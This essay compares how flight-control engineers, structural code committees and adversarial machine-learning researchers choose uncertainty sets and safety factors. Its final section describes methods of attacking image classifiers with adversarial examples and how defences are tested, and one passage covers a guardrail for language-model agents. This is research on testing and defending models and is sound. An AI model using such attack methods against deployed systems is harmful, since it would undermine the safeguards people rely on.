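In one example, a system has two uncertain parts, A and B. A signal grows tenfold on its way from B to A and shrinks to a hundredth on its way from A to B. If a is the error in A and b the error in B, one trip round the loop multiplies the signal by 10 × a × 0.01 × b, or 0.1ab. That stays below 1 as long as both errors are below about 3.16. A lumped Δ also includes a connection that doesn't exist, which sends the enlarged signal at A straight out of B. One trip through that connection multiplies the signal by ten times the error, so the stability guarantee holds only for errors below 0.1. Leaving out the connection makes the permitted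 errors about 32 times larger without changing the controller.

The general version is the structured singular value, μ (mu), which Doyle introduced in 1982. It is one divided by the size of the smallest permitted error that makes the loop unstable, so μ is 0.316 in the structured example and 10 for the lumped set. A value below 1 means the loop is stable for every error up to size 1. Computing μ exactly is hard for large systems, so engineers calculate upper and lower bounds and base the guarantee on the upper one.

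A structured set justifies a less conservative design only if the real system has that structure. If A and B share a hydraulic supply, a pressure drop could link them in a way that the structured set rules out. An engineer who adds structure is claiming to know how the parts can and can't affect one another, and someone should check that claim as carefully as the sizes of the errors.

### Gain and phase margins

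Engineers used simpler sets, defined by gain and phase margins, long before μ and still do. The gain margin is how much the loop's response can strengthen or weaken before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of a cycle at the frequency where the loop neither amplifies nor weakens a signal. The common flight-control requirement is 6 decibels and 45 degrees, so the loop should remain stable if its response doubles or halves, or if its signals arrive an eighth of a cycle late.

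A phase margin in degrees can mislead an engineer who is worried about delay. For every k, the camera loop without delay has an unlimited gain margin and a phase margin of 90 degrees, twice the usual requirement. But that phase margin allows only 0.157 seconds of delay at k = 10, and 0.0157 seconds at k = 100. In an example in the online lesson *Stability margins*, a loop with a phase margin of only 45 degrees can tolerate nearly a second of delay, because its critical frequency is about 0.8 radians per second. An engineer who expects a particular delay should therefore specify the margin in seconds.

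The gain margin also covers only changes in strength, and the phase margin only extra lag, so neither covers both at once. Grauer warns that a loop can pass both tests and still have almost no tolerance for a small combined change. A third measure, the shortest distance to instability for any mixture of the two, covers this case and also guarantees a minimum gain margin and a minimum phase margin.

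### Who chose 6 decibels and 45 degrees?

The figures are in MIL-F-9490D, which the US Air Force issued in June 1975. Boeing engineers drafted it under an Air Force contract, with a steering committee of Air Force engineers. The required margins vary with frequency and speed. Within the aircraft's normal range of speeds, the 6 decibels and 45 degrees apply to the middle frequencies. Very slow movements need only 4.5 decibels and 30 degrees, and frequencies above the airframe's first bending mode need 8 decibels and 60 degrees, because models and tests are less accurate there. The requirements are also lower at speeds beyond the normal range, where the Air Force was willing to accept less stability.

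So the table follows the same reasoning as W, with larger errors where the model is poorer. There is less evidence for the actual numbers. Boeing describes them as within the range used in "previous successful procurements", and as the minimum for largely trouble-free service. Its discussion of the margins includes no calculation of the 6 or the 45. It cites one report that recommends 6 decibels for an aircraft at rest, and another that recommends 12. A record of successful aircraft is decent evidence that such margins were enough for aircraft of that kind. It can't show whether smaller margins would have failed, or whether the same margins suit a very different design.

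The margins are largest at high frequencies, where they are also hardest to check. Boeing expected that ground and flight tests would usually not reveal the margin there, so most manufacturers would have to demonstrate it by analysis, using the same model whose errors the margin is meant to cover.

The specification also let a manufacturer derive its own margins, with the Air Force's approval. The manufacturer would estimate how far each property might vary in service and choose an acceptable probability of exceeding that range, based on how critical the function was. The resulting margins still had to be at least half the standard ones. This method ties the uncertainty set to an explicit probability, but the manufacturer proposes that probability and the buyer has to judge it.

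Northrop and Lockheed-Georgia's *Validation of MIL-F-9490D* (1977) compared the new requirements with aircraft the two manufacturers had already built. Northrop rated the stability-margin requirement good as it stood, although its YF-17, a prototype fighter, met it only in part. Lockheed rated the requirement too strict, although its C-5A, a heavy transport, met it in full. Neither company, then, was simply defending its own aircraft. But two aircraft are a small sample, and the companies used existing data instead of running new experiments to find out how much margin an aircraft needs.

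*Flight Control Systems* (Department of Defense, 2008) replaced the 1975 document and directed designers of new aircraft to a standard from SAE International, an engineering association. That standard keeps the 6 decibels and 45 degrees.

### The limit on what feedback can do

It would be convenient to avoid the argument by designing for a very large set, but a theorem that Hendrik Bode published in 1945 limits how far engineers can go. Let S be the sensitivity, the size of an error with feedback divided by its size without. If S is 0.1 at some frequency, feedback removes 90% of a disturbance there, and if S is 2, feedback doubles it. For any loop whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

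∫ ln|S| dω = π × (sum of the unstable growth rates),

where the integral runs over all frequencies. The right-hand side is zero if neither the system nor its controller is unstable on its own. Negative values of ln|S| then have to balance positive ones exactly, so a controller that reduces errors at some frequencies must increase them at others. Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it.

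A controller that reduces disturbances at some frequencies has to amplify them at others. This amplification must fall within the available bandwidth, because the designer can't shape the response precisely beyond it. Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth from 0 to 10 radians per second. If it can spread the amplification evenly between 10 and 40, it more than doubles disturbances there. If it has only the range from 10 to 20, it multiplies them by ten. The larger the peak in the sensitivity function S, the closer the loop comes to instability.

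Instability limits how robust any controller can make a system. Without control, the X-29's nose would diverge at a rate of up to 6 per second, and Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick. With an available bandwidth of 40 radians per second and good performance up to 3 radians per second, his approximation puts the lowest possible peak in S at about 1.75. A controller close to this ideal has a phase margin of 35 degrees. Several teams had argued heatedly over why none of them could reach 45 degrees, and the aircraft flew only after it received an exemption. Stein argues that they could have found the problem with a short calculation at the start.

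Grauer finds the calculation useful for understanding the trade-off but too imprecise to set exact limits. However, the NASA X-29 models he used support Stein on this point, because the two most unstable cases have phase margins of about 35 degrees.

NASA faced a similar problem with the X-59, an aircraft built to test quieter supersonic flight. It is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structure also starts to bend at about half the frequency, so the designers had little room. They first adopted the general military margins, then replaced them with lower ones from an engineering analysis. They had a good argument for this, since the military margins allow for an aircraft's whole life and the X-59 has a narrower mission. But they made the change after the original margins had proved hard to meet, and a revision made at that point raises the question of whether the engineers would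 have found the smaller uncertainty set convincing beforehand.

These margins apply only to small movements unless engineers also account for hardware limits. Stein simulated his X-29 controller with a limit on how fast the control surfaces can move. The response to small commands was stable, but once the surfaces reached their maximum speed, a slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge. Boeing's guide requires manufacturers to include such effects in their analysis.

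### A guardrail that trusts one estimate

Control theorists also define sets of possible states for cases where the controller can't be sure what situation it is in. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI agents built on language models. Most guardrails, the programs that check an AI system's outputs, can only block an action. Blocking does little to help a car that is already heading for an obstacle, so the paper's guardrail replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

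The method used by Pandya and colleagues depends on a "safe set", which contains every situation from which the agent can avoid failure at all later times. Failure means an event in the world, such as a collision, but the agent has only a text description of the world, and one description can fit several situations. A robust version would require that none of the situations fitting the description is a failure. Pandya and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use a single estimate of the situation instead, to keep the presentation simple, and they refer readers to existing theory for the robust version.

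This leaves out the agent's uncertainty about where it is. If a description fits an obstacle anywhere from 6 to 14 metres away and the estimate is 10, a swerve that works at 10 metres could count as safe even if it fails at 6. A guardrail that accounted for the whole range would brake earlier, and would sometimes brake unnecessarily. The training method also averages over possible next outcomes instead of using the worst one, so it does not give a robust guarantee.

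In a simulated driving test, the guardrail reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with access to the simulation's true state failed in 13.2%, and GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting, failed in 59.4%. This is a large improvement for a guardrail built on a very small language model. Its remaining errors were mostly missed dangers. It hardly ever rejected a safe action, but it flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery then failed. The experiment doesn't show how many of these misses come from using a single estimate, because the guardrail also had to learn to drive from text. It learned in a simulator with a fixed definition of failure, so its training covered only the dangers that the simulator could produce.

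## How do structural engineers set safety factors?

Structural engineers take most of their safety factors from published codes. The code committees chose these factors largely by studying structures that had already served well, and since about 1980 they have used probability theory to make the results more consistent. The evidence for the factors is therefore similar to the evidence for the 6-decibel and 45-degree margins in flight control, except that the committees have also calculated roughly how safe their factors make structures.

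### One factor on stress

Until the 1960s, designers kept the stress (force per unit of area) in each part of a structure, under its expected loads, below the strength of the material divided by a single safety factor. If a designer may use only 60% of the stress at which steel yields, or starts to deform permanently, the factor is 5/3. In *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a retrospective for the US standards agency NIST, the engineer Bruce Ellingwood calls such a figure a value judgement based on experience, and nobody knew what risk of failure it implied.

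A safety factor also means little unless you know which strength it divides. According to Taras (2021), in *Structural Reliability*, steel designers around 1930 divided the stress at which steel breaks by 3.0, and around 1950 they divided the stress at which it yields by about 1.7. The smaller factor barely changed the allowed stress, which was about 140 megapascals under the older rule and 141 with a factor of 1.7 on steel that yields at 240 megapascals.

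A more serious problem is that a single factor treats predictable and unpredictable loads alike. Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos and two colleagues explained this in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, which the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) published in 1980. In one example, a heavy concrete slab roof and a thin folded-plate concrete roof are designed for the same snow load, using the same allowable stresses. The slab is less likely to fail because more of its total load is its own weight, which engineers can predict much better than snow.

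The method can be unsafe when one load counteracts another. In the team's second example, a structure's weight compresses its base with 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls up on one side with 500. The net pull is 100 and the material can resist 200, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load is 20% higher than expected, its pull rises to 600, the net pull reaches 200, and the base cracks. The team notes that engineers have blamed this effect for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

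### Separate factors for loads and strengths

Limit state design begins with a list of the ways in which a structure can become unfit for use. In an ultimate limit state, part of it breaks, buckles or overturns. In a serviceability limit state, it stands but does its job badly, for example because a floor sags. For ultimate limit states, the US version, called load and resistance factor design (LRFD), requires that

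φR ≥ γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + …

R is the calculated strength of a part, and each Q is the effect of one load on it. The resistance factor φ is below 1, so it reduces the calculated strength. The load factors γ are usually above 1 and are larger for less predictable loads.

The National Bureau of Standards team recommended multiplying a structure's own weight by 1.2 and the load from snow, or from people and furniture, by 1.6. Suppose two roofs each have an expected load of 100. The heavy one weighs 80 and carries 20 of snow, so it must be designed for 1.2 × 80 + 1.6 × 20 = 128. The light one weighs 20 and carries 80 of snow, so it must be designed for 152. Where a structure's weight helps hold it down, the designer counts only 90% of the weight and multiplies the wind load by 1.3. In the example with counteracting loads, this gives 360 of compression against a pull of 650. The design fails the check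 because the net pull of 290 exceeds the material's strength of 200.

Real loads can exceed the ones used in these sums. The US standard of the time set the design snow load and wind speed at levels that the weather had a 2% chance of exceeding in any year. The chance of exceeding a given level at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The load factor has to cover the excess, as well as errors in the load model and in the analysis that turns loads into forces.

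The resistance factor accounts for weak material, parts smaller than drawn, and simplifications in the strength formula. Code writers can also lower it for parts that would break without warning or that matter most to the structure. These adjustments depend on how bad a failure would be and don't come from the statistics. An earlier proposal for steel set the target failure probability for connections about 300 times lower than for beams and columns, a figure the team describes as arbitrary.

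Europe's structural standards, the Eurocodes, use the same idea with different numbers. BSI's *Eurocode* (2002), the British edition of the volume on the basis of design, recommends factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones. Each factor covers uncertainty in both the load and the model of its effects. A further factor, applied to strength, covers uncertainty in the material and the model of resistance.

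### The reliability index

To decide how large these factors should be, code writers need a common measure of safety. They use the reliability index, β. For a strength and a load that vary independently,

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²),

where σ_R and σ_Q are the standard deviations of the strength and the load. The top line is the average margin, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that margin. A part fails when its margin falls below zero, so β counts the standard deviations between the average margin and failure.

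Suppose a factory makes beams with a mean strength of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, for a load with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Then β is 100/√800, or 3.54. If strength and load both follow bell curves, the probability of failure is about 2 in 10,000. A careless factory makes beams with the same mean strength but a standard deviation of 40. Their β is 100/√2,000, or 2.24, and the probability of failure is about 1 in 79. The safety factor, mean strength divided by mean load, is 2 in both cases, but the careless factory's beams are about 60 times as likely to fail.

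Adding material is an expensive way to compensate for beams that vary in strength. If the standard deviation of the careless factory's beams stayed at 20% of the mean, their mean strength would have to rise from 200 to 373 to bring β up to 3.54. Halving the standard deviation would achieve the same β without raising the mean. *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025) proposes allowing manufacturers with better quality control to use smaller safety factors, and gives a formula for the reduction.

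The Eurocode includes a method for turning a target β into separate factors for strength and load. The designer uses a strength 0.8β standard deviations below its mean and a load 0.7β standard deviations above its mean. The 0.8 and 0.7 are below 1 because strength and load will rarely be at their worst together. For a target of 3.8, the careful factory's design strength is 200 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 20, or 139. Codes usually start from the strength that 5% of specimens fall below, here 167, so the strength factor is 167/139, or 1.20. The same calculation for the careless factory gives 134/78, or about 1.71.

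These probabilities depend heavily on the assumed curves. If the careful factory's strength and load follow lognormal distributions, which have longer upper tails, with the same means and standard deviations as before, the probability of failure rises from 1 in 4,900 to about 1 in 1,400. The calculations behind the Eurocode's targets use bell curves for variable loads "for simplicity", although BSI says extreme-value distributions would be more appropriate.

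### Calibrating a code to existing buildings

The formula for β does not determine how large β should be. Ellingwood and Galambos's team settled this mainly by calculating β for designs that engineers already accepted, a method known as calibration. For typical beams, columns, walls and connections that met the US standards of 1979, in materials from steel to timber, β ranged from 1.5 for some metal parts in tension to more than 7 for certain masonry walls, but many common parts fell between 2.5 and 3.0.

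The team then chose targets within the range of existing practice: 3.0 for a structure's own weight combined with snow or with people and furniture, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. From these they derived one set of load factors for all materials, because different factors for steel and concrete would be confusing in a building that contains both. The committee for each material could still adjust the final reliability by choosing its own resistance factors. The new designs were to be essentially the same overall as the old ones, but more consistent with each other.

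Taken literally, the three targets correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 740, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25. These are the probabilities that a single part reaches its calculated limit, which need not mean that the building collapses. Even so, the earthquake figure looks alarming. The National Bureau of Standards team thought the difference might not be real, because simple calculations leave out many effects that help real buildings, and structures didn't seem to be having problems. They left it to the profession to justify the lower values or raise them. Although a lack of problems is good evidence about loads that buildings meet every year, it is much weaker evidence about severe earthquakes, which most buildings never experience.

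The Eurocode has a similar origin. BSI gives "calibration to a long experience of building tradition" as the leading principle for most of its factors. The target for ordinary buildings is a β of 3.8 over 50 years, or a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. It can't be compared directly with the American 3.0, because each depends on the distributions that its authors assumed. The Eurocode's guidance also varies the target with the consequences of failure:

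| Examples | Minimum β over 50 years | Approximate failure probability | Multiplier on load factors | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouses, farm stores | 3.3 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.9 | The designer |
| Homes, offices | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 | 1.0 | A colleague |
| Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 | 1.1 | Another organisation |

BSI warns that these probabilities are "notional". Code writers use them to compare designs, and the probabilities don't necessarily match the rate at which buildings fail. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* covers a large range of design situations and finds that the average β is above the target, but that β varies widely and a non-negligible share of designs falls short.

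A second generation of the Eurocodes is due in 2027. According to *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’* (Formichi, 2025), slides by the chair of the responsible committee, it keeps 3.8 as the central reference value and the load factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable loads. An optimisation method had produced quite different factors: 1.20 for permanent loads, 1.60 for people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. Under those factors, the required strength of a light roof that weighs 20 units and carries 80 units of snow would have risen from 147 to 212.

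Formichi quotes three reasons for caution from a 2024 report by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. The reasons were that the theory behind the optimised factors was open to question, the track record showed no urgent need for change, and the economic consequences could be large. The second reason is fair for snow, which tests many roofs every winter. The third is about cost, not safety, so setting the factors is partly a decision about how much to spend. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) write in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* that the debate continues.

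### Why aircraft use 1.5

Aircraft designers still apply a single factor to loads. They set a limit load, roughly the highest load they expect in service, and make the structure strong enough to carry 1.5 times as much. US federal regulations require this factor unless they specify another.

Zipay, Modlin and Larsen trace the history of the aircraft safety factor in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. In the early 1920s the factor was nominally 2.0, and design loads varied with the type of aircraft. The US Air Corps introduced 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. Engineers also set this factor by calibration rather than by a single calculation, decades before anyone computed β for a building. They had observed that aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely, and a common figure let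 them hold different types to one standard.

The safety factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. Zipay and colleagues say it doesn't cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, manufacturing errors or variation in materials. Designers account for material variation separately, by using strength values with an agreed statistical basis. The three engineers call it "serendipitous" if the spare strength saves an aircraft with a misdrilled hole.

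Hansson, by contrast, says safety factors are also meant to cover weak materials and human error. Part of the disagreement is about the difference between what a safety factor is meant to cover and what it covers in practice. A wing with spare strength may survive a bad rivet even if nobody planned for one. But an engineer who uses that strength to justify accepting bad rivets can't also rely on it in a storm.

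In rare cases, aircraft meet loads above the limit. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5 g, before the crew regained control. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up near Gotemba, Japan, in turbulence that investigators judged to be considerably beyond the design limit. A larger safety factor would cover more such cases, but the added weight would reduce what the aircraft can do.

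### Who decides

In the United States, a committee of researchers, building-code officials, and representatives of industry, professional bodies and trade associations adopted the 1980 load factors in 1982, after public review and a ballot. According to NIST's retrospective, the factors then stayed essentially unchanged up to the 1998 edition of the load standard, and the International Building Code of 2000 adopted them. Such codes become binding when legislatures or regulators adopt them. Ellingwood, who led the project, writes that code writers answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" on behalf of society. He credits the project's success partly to the National Bureau of Standards' reputation for not representing any special interest, which is a participant's view but a plausible one.

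European countries share a method but choose many of the numbers themselves. Each publishes a national annex with its own values, which can reflect climate, ways of life and, as JRC's *Eurocodes What are they* (2022) puts it, different "levels of protection". National authorities also choose the target β. Under the new Eurocode, they are to consider the public's aversion to failure as well as three things engineers can estimate: the consequences of failure, whether it would come with a warning, and the cost of reducing the risk.

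Failures prompt many code revisions. Bureau staff investigated the damage from Hurricane Camille in 1969 and the San Fernando earthquake in 1971, and the snow and rain loads that preceded the collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena's roof in 1978. These and other investigations revealed deficiencies in the codes. Ellingwood thinks judgement and experience work well while a technology is stable or changes slowly. That doesn't describe AI well. When methods change quickly, engineers may learn that a safety factor was too small only after people have died.

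### Can probabilities replace safety factors?

The beams from the two factories are a good argument for probabilistic design, since the same safety factor can hide a sixtyfold difference in risk. But Doorn and Hansson argue that most applications involve too much uncertainty to calculate an objective probability of failure, and they would keep safety factors for the dangers that such calculations leave out.

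Calibration gives this some support. β reflects only the variation that somebody has modelled, but the 1980 team matched their new designs to old ones, so the new designs kept whatever reserve the old ones had against dangers the calculation left out. A committee that lowered its safety factors until designs only just met a calculated target might remove that reserve without noticing.

Nobody knows how large the reserve of strength is, and more strength alone would have done little to help the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which began twisting in the wind in 1940. Defenders of probabilistic design can reply that engineers should also express their doubts about the theory as probabilities. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, agrees that this approach should in principle handle every uncertainty, but notes that in practice engineers still add quality assurance and robust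 design.

Clausen and Cantwell offer a way to reconcile the two sides by treating safety factor rules as methods for making decisions with incomplete data, not as definitions of what makes a decision right. On this view, a committee can use probabilities to choose a factor, and a designer can apply it without doing any probability theory, as already happens in LRFD.

Neither method reliably protects against gross human error. If someone omits half the reinforcement or misreads a drawing, the real structure differs from the one in the calculation, and a factor of 1.5 may be far too small. BSI states that the actual frequency of failure depends significantly on human error, which the Eurocode's factors don't consider. The second-generation Eurocode also makes no allowance for gross errors.

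Suppose that one design in 1,000 contains a gross error and that one in ten of those fails. These errors add a risk of 1 in 10,000, more than the 1 in 14,000 the target allows for everything else. If extra strength does nothing about the errors, raising β from 3.8 to 4.3 lowers the total risk from about 17 to 11 in 100,000. Keeping β at 3.8 and adding an independent check that catches nine errors in ten lowers it to about 8. The figures are invented, but they show why the Eurocode's guidance normally prefers measures such as outside checking to higher load factors for the buildings whose failure would do the most harm.

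Engineers can also limit the damage from errors and accidents they failed to foresee. In 1968 a gas explosion in one flat brought down a corner of Ronan Point, a London tower block. The new Eurocode says that unforeseen events should not cause disproportionate damage, a property that Formichi and other engineers call robustness. For most structures, however, the code assumes that ordinary design provides enough robustness.

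## How do machine-learning researchers decide what an attacker may do?

Researchers who defend image classifiers usually assume that an attacker can change every pixel by up to a small fixed amount, most often 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. They chose this limit largely because it is easy to define and test, and few real attackers have a reason to stay within it. Researchers have no comparable limit for attacks on language models, so they instead specify how much access, skill, time and money the attacker has.

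### Small changes to every pixel

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "horse" or "truck", to a picture. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture it had labeled correctly by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photos, has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 values in all. The uncertainty set that has dominated research since 2014 allows an attacker to change all of these values at once, as long as none changes by more than a limit, ε.

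Changes too small to see can still matter because they add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. Suppose the input has 3,072 values, the typical weight is 0.1, and the attacker moves each value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum. The sum rises by 0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 3. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the sum would typically move by about 0.06. The attacker therefore moves the sum about 55 times as far as random noise of the same size would.

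### Where 8/255 came from

Goodfellow and colleagues had a good reason to let an attacker make only very small changes to an image. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier shouldn't change its answer over a difference that small. In their best-known example, changing values by about 1/255 of the range altered a network's label for a photo of a panda. For handwritten digits, they allowed changes of up to a quarter of the range, because each pixel is roughly either ink or no ink and people can still read the result.

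Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made 8 a standard limit for CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture how similar two pictures look, and they called a limit on how much each pixel may change a natural choice, but they didn't explain why they used 8. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that earlier tests on larger photos used limits from 2 to 32.

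Mądry and colleagues do argue for an upper limit. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then tell the pictures apart. Together, the two papers' arguments place a sensible limit between 1 and 127 steps, which leaves a wide choice.

Later researchers kept the 8, partly because a shared figure lets them compare defences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted 8/255 for the field's main leaderboard and 4/255 for the larger photos of the ImageNet collection. It explains that researchers chose these limits so that the correct label should stay the same for every picture in the set. Flight-control engineers similarly kept the 6 decibels and 45 degrees, but the Air Force could point to aircraft that had flown safely with margins like these.

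The explanation about labels isn't quite right either. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people pictures that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. In one picture labelled as a horse, people no longer saw a horse. A classifier that agreed with human viewers would be marked wrong on such pictures, so the test set includes some that no defence should be expected to classify by their original label.

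### Training against the worst change

The usual defence is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues write as

min over θ of the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, δ for the attacker's change, S for the set of permitted changes and L for the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. For each training picture, a program searches S for the change that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the average loss on the changed pictures, and repeats both steps many times.

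The formula takes the worst-case loss over changes to each picture, then averages over pictures, so a particular picture can still be vulnerable when the overall score is good. The search for the worst change is also approximate. Mądry and colleagues found that repeated searches from different starting points ended with very similar losses, which is decent evidence that they weren't missing much, though they acknowledge that isolated worse cases could exist.

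Progress since then has been real but slow. RobustBench gives these figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as of April 2026:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (top of the leaderboard) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

On CIFAR-100, which has pictures similar to CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench is only 42.66%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 model on 300 million artificial pictures. They estimate that matching human performance with the same methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

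These scores are upper limits, because they count the pictures on which the testers' attacks failed, and a better attack can only lower them. One model scores 75.28% on the leaderboard's standard attacks and 73.10% on stronger ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the higher figure and ranks that model first, but it comes second on the lower one. Some corrections have been much larger. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites three studies that together showed that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. These corrections all stayed within the agreed set and did not address whether it was the right one.

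### A proof, but for a different set

One way out of this cycle is to prove that no permitted change can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do so by replacing the classifier's single answer with a vote. A program makes many copies of the picture, adds random bell-curve noise to every value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the winning answer has probability p, no change shorter than

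R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original, and 90% of them are classified as "horse". The best case for the attacker is that all the other answers lie on one side, behind a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. Altering the picture shifts the whole cloud. A shift of 1.28 standard deviations towards the boundary puts half the cloud across it, and any smaller shift leaves "horse" with a majority. Structural engineers call this distance a reliability index.

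The program can't calculate p exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies. This is a rare case where the statistical assumptions are guaranteed to hold, because the program generates the noise itself, drawing each copy independently from a known distribution.

R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. Within a distance of 0.64, the attacker can change one value by 64% of its range, or all 3,072 values by about 3/255 each. Changing them all by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74, so this certificate doesn't cover the standard set. To reach 1.74 with the same noise, p would have to be about 99.975%. By the 3/n rule, the program would need about 12,000 noisy copies with no dissenting votes to support that figure at 95% confidence.

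On ImageNet, the method gave the right answer with a certified distance of at least 0.5 for 49% of test photos. The same classifier labelled 67% of photos correctly when no certificate was required. At a distance of 3, the best certified figure was 12%. These distances are small for large photos. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about a third of one step out of 255.

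Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone can't justify a certificate for any larger set. So the set's round shape comes from the noise used in the proof, not from a study of attackers. The 1-gigabyte limit in the zlib proof had a similar origin.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right, and it doesn't cover most of what can happen to a photograph. Turning a picture slightly moves its edges onto different pixels and can change many pixel values by a large amount. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that the best classifiers of the time were vulnerable to rotations and small sideways shifts. It also found that the usual search methods can't reliably find the worst rotation, so a test of rotations may give a misleadingly good score. Putting a sticker on a road sign or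 substituting a completely different picture will usually change the image by far more than the certified distance too.

### Few attackers are confined to the set

Gilmer and colleagues looked at what real attackers want and which inputs they could use to get it. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to keep the match watchable, but viewers will accept a cropped picture. A spammer can write the whole message from scratch, as long as it still carries the advertisement. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. None of them starts with a random picture and makes changes nobody can see.

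Well over fifty papers had assumed, roughly, that an attacker may make only changes that nobody could see, and many of them cited security as the reason. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to limit themselves this way, and found no convincing example. The most common motivating scenario was an altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. They point out that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing one anyway.

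The pixel limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually changes many pixel values by far more than the limit.

To show how much the choice of rules matters, Gilmer and colleagues tested the handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence for such digits under the standard rules. It had kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack in its original evaluation. When the attacker could change the background freely while leaving the digit readable, accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack that required no knowledge of the model needed a median of six tries to fool the classifier.

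If any mistake will do, an attacker can submit ordinary, unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. In 2017 experiments by Mądry and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 4.8% of ordinary pictures without adversarial training and 12.7% with it. On average, the attacker would need about 21 pictures to find a mistake in the undefended network and about 8 in the defended one.

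### Is the small set a necessary first test?

Croce and colleagues answer that resistance to small pixel changes is "necessary but not sufficient". An attacker who can make any change that keeps the digit readable can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails against small changes fails against that attacker. Testing small changes is therefore an easy way to reject bad defences. It also ensures that laboratories measure the same thing and can compare their results. Researchers have used these tests for a decade to show that they can't yet solve even this simple version of the problem.

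The argument works only if real attackers can make those changes. Someone with a can of paint can't adjust each pixel in a camera's image by a chosen amount. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises a similar problem for programs that detect network intrusions. Their attackers usually can't see the model's internals, and the features the model reads constrain one another. The paper cites an earlier finding of no concrete evidence that any real intruder has used a model's gradients, the internal signals on which most research attacks rely. Passing the small-change test may be neither necessary nor sufficient for such a program to be secure.

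Goodfellow and colleagues originally intended the small set of permitted changes as a toy problem, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues report that it mostly hadn't, since the best defences trained directly against the permitted changes and seemed to gain little against anything else. Croce and colleagues cite some later studies in which training did help against unfamiliar changes, so the benefit can carry over, but it can't be assumed for a particular defence.

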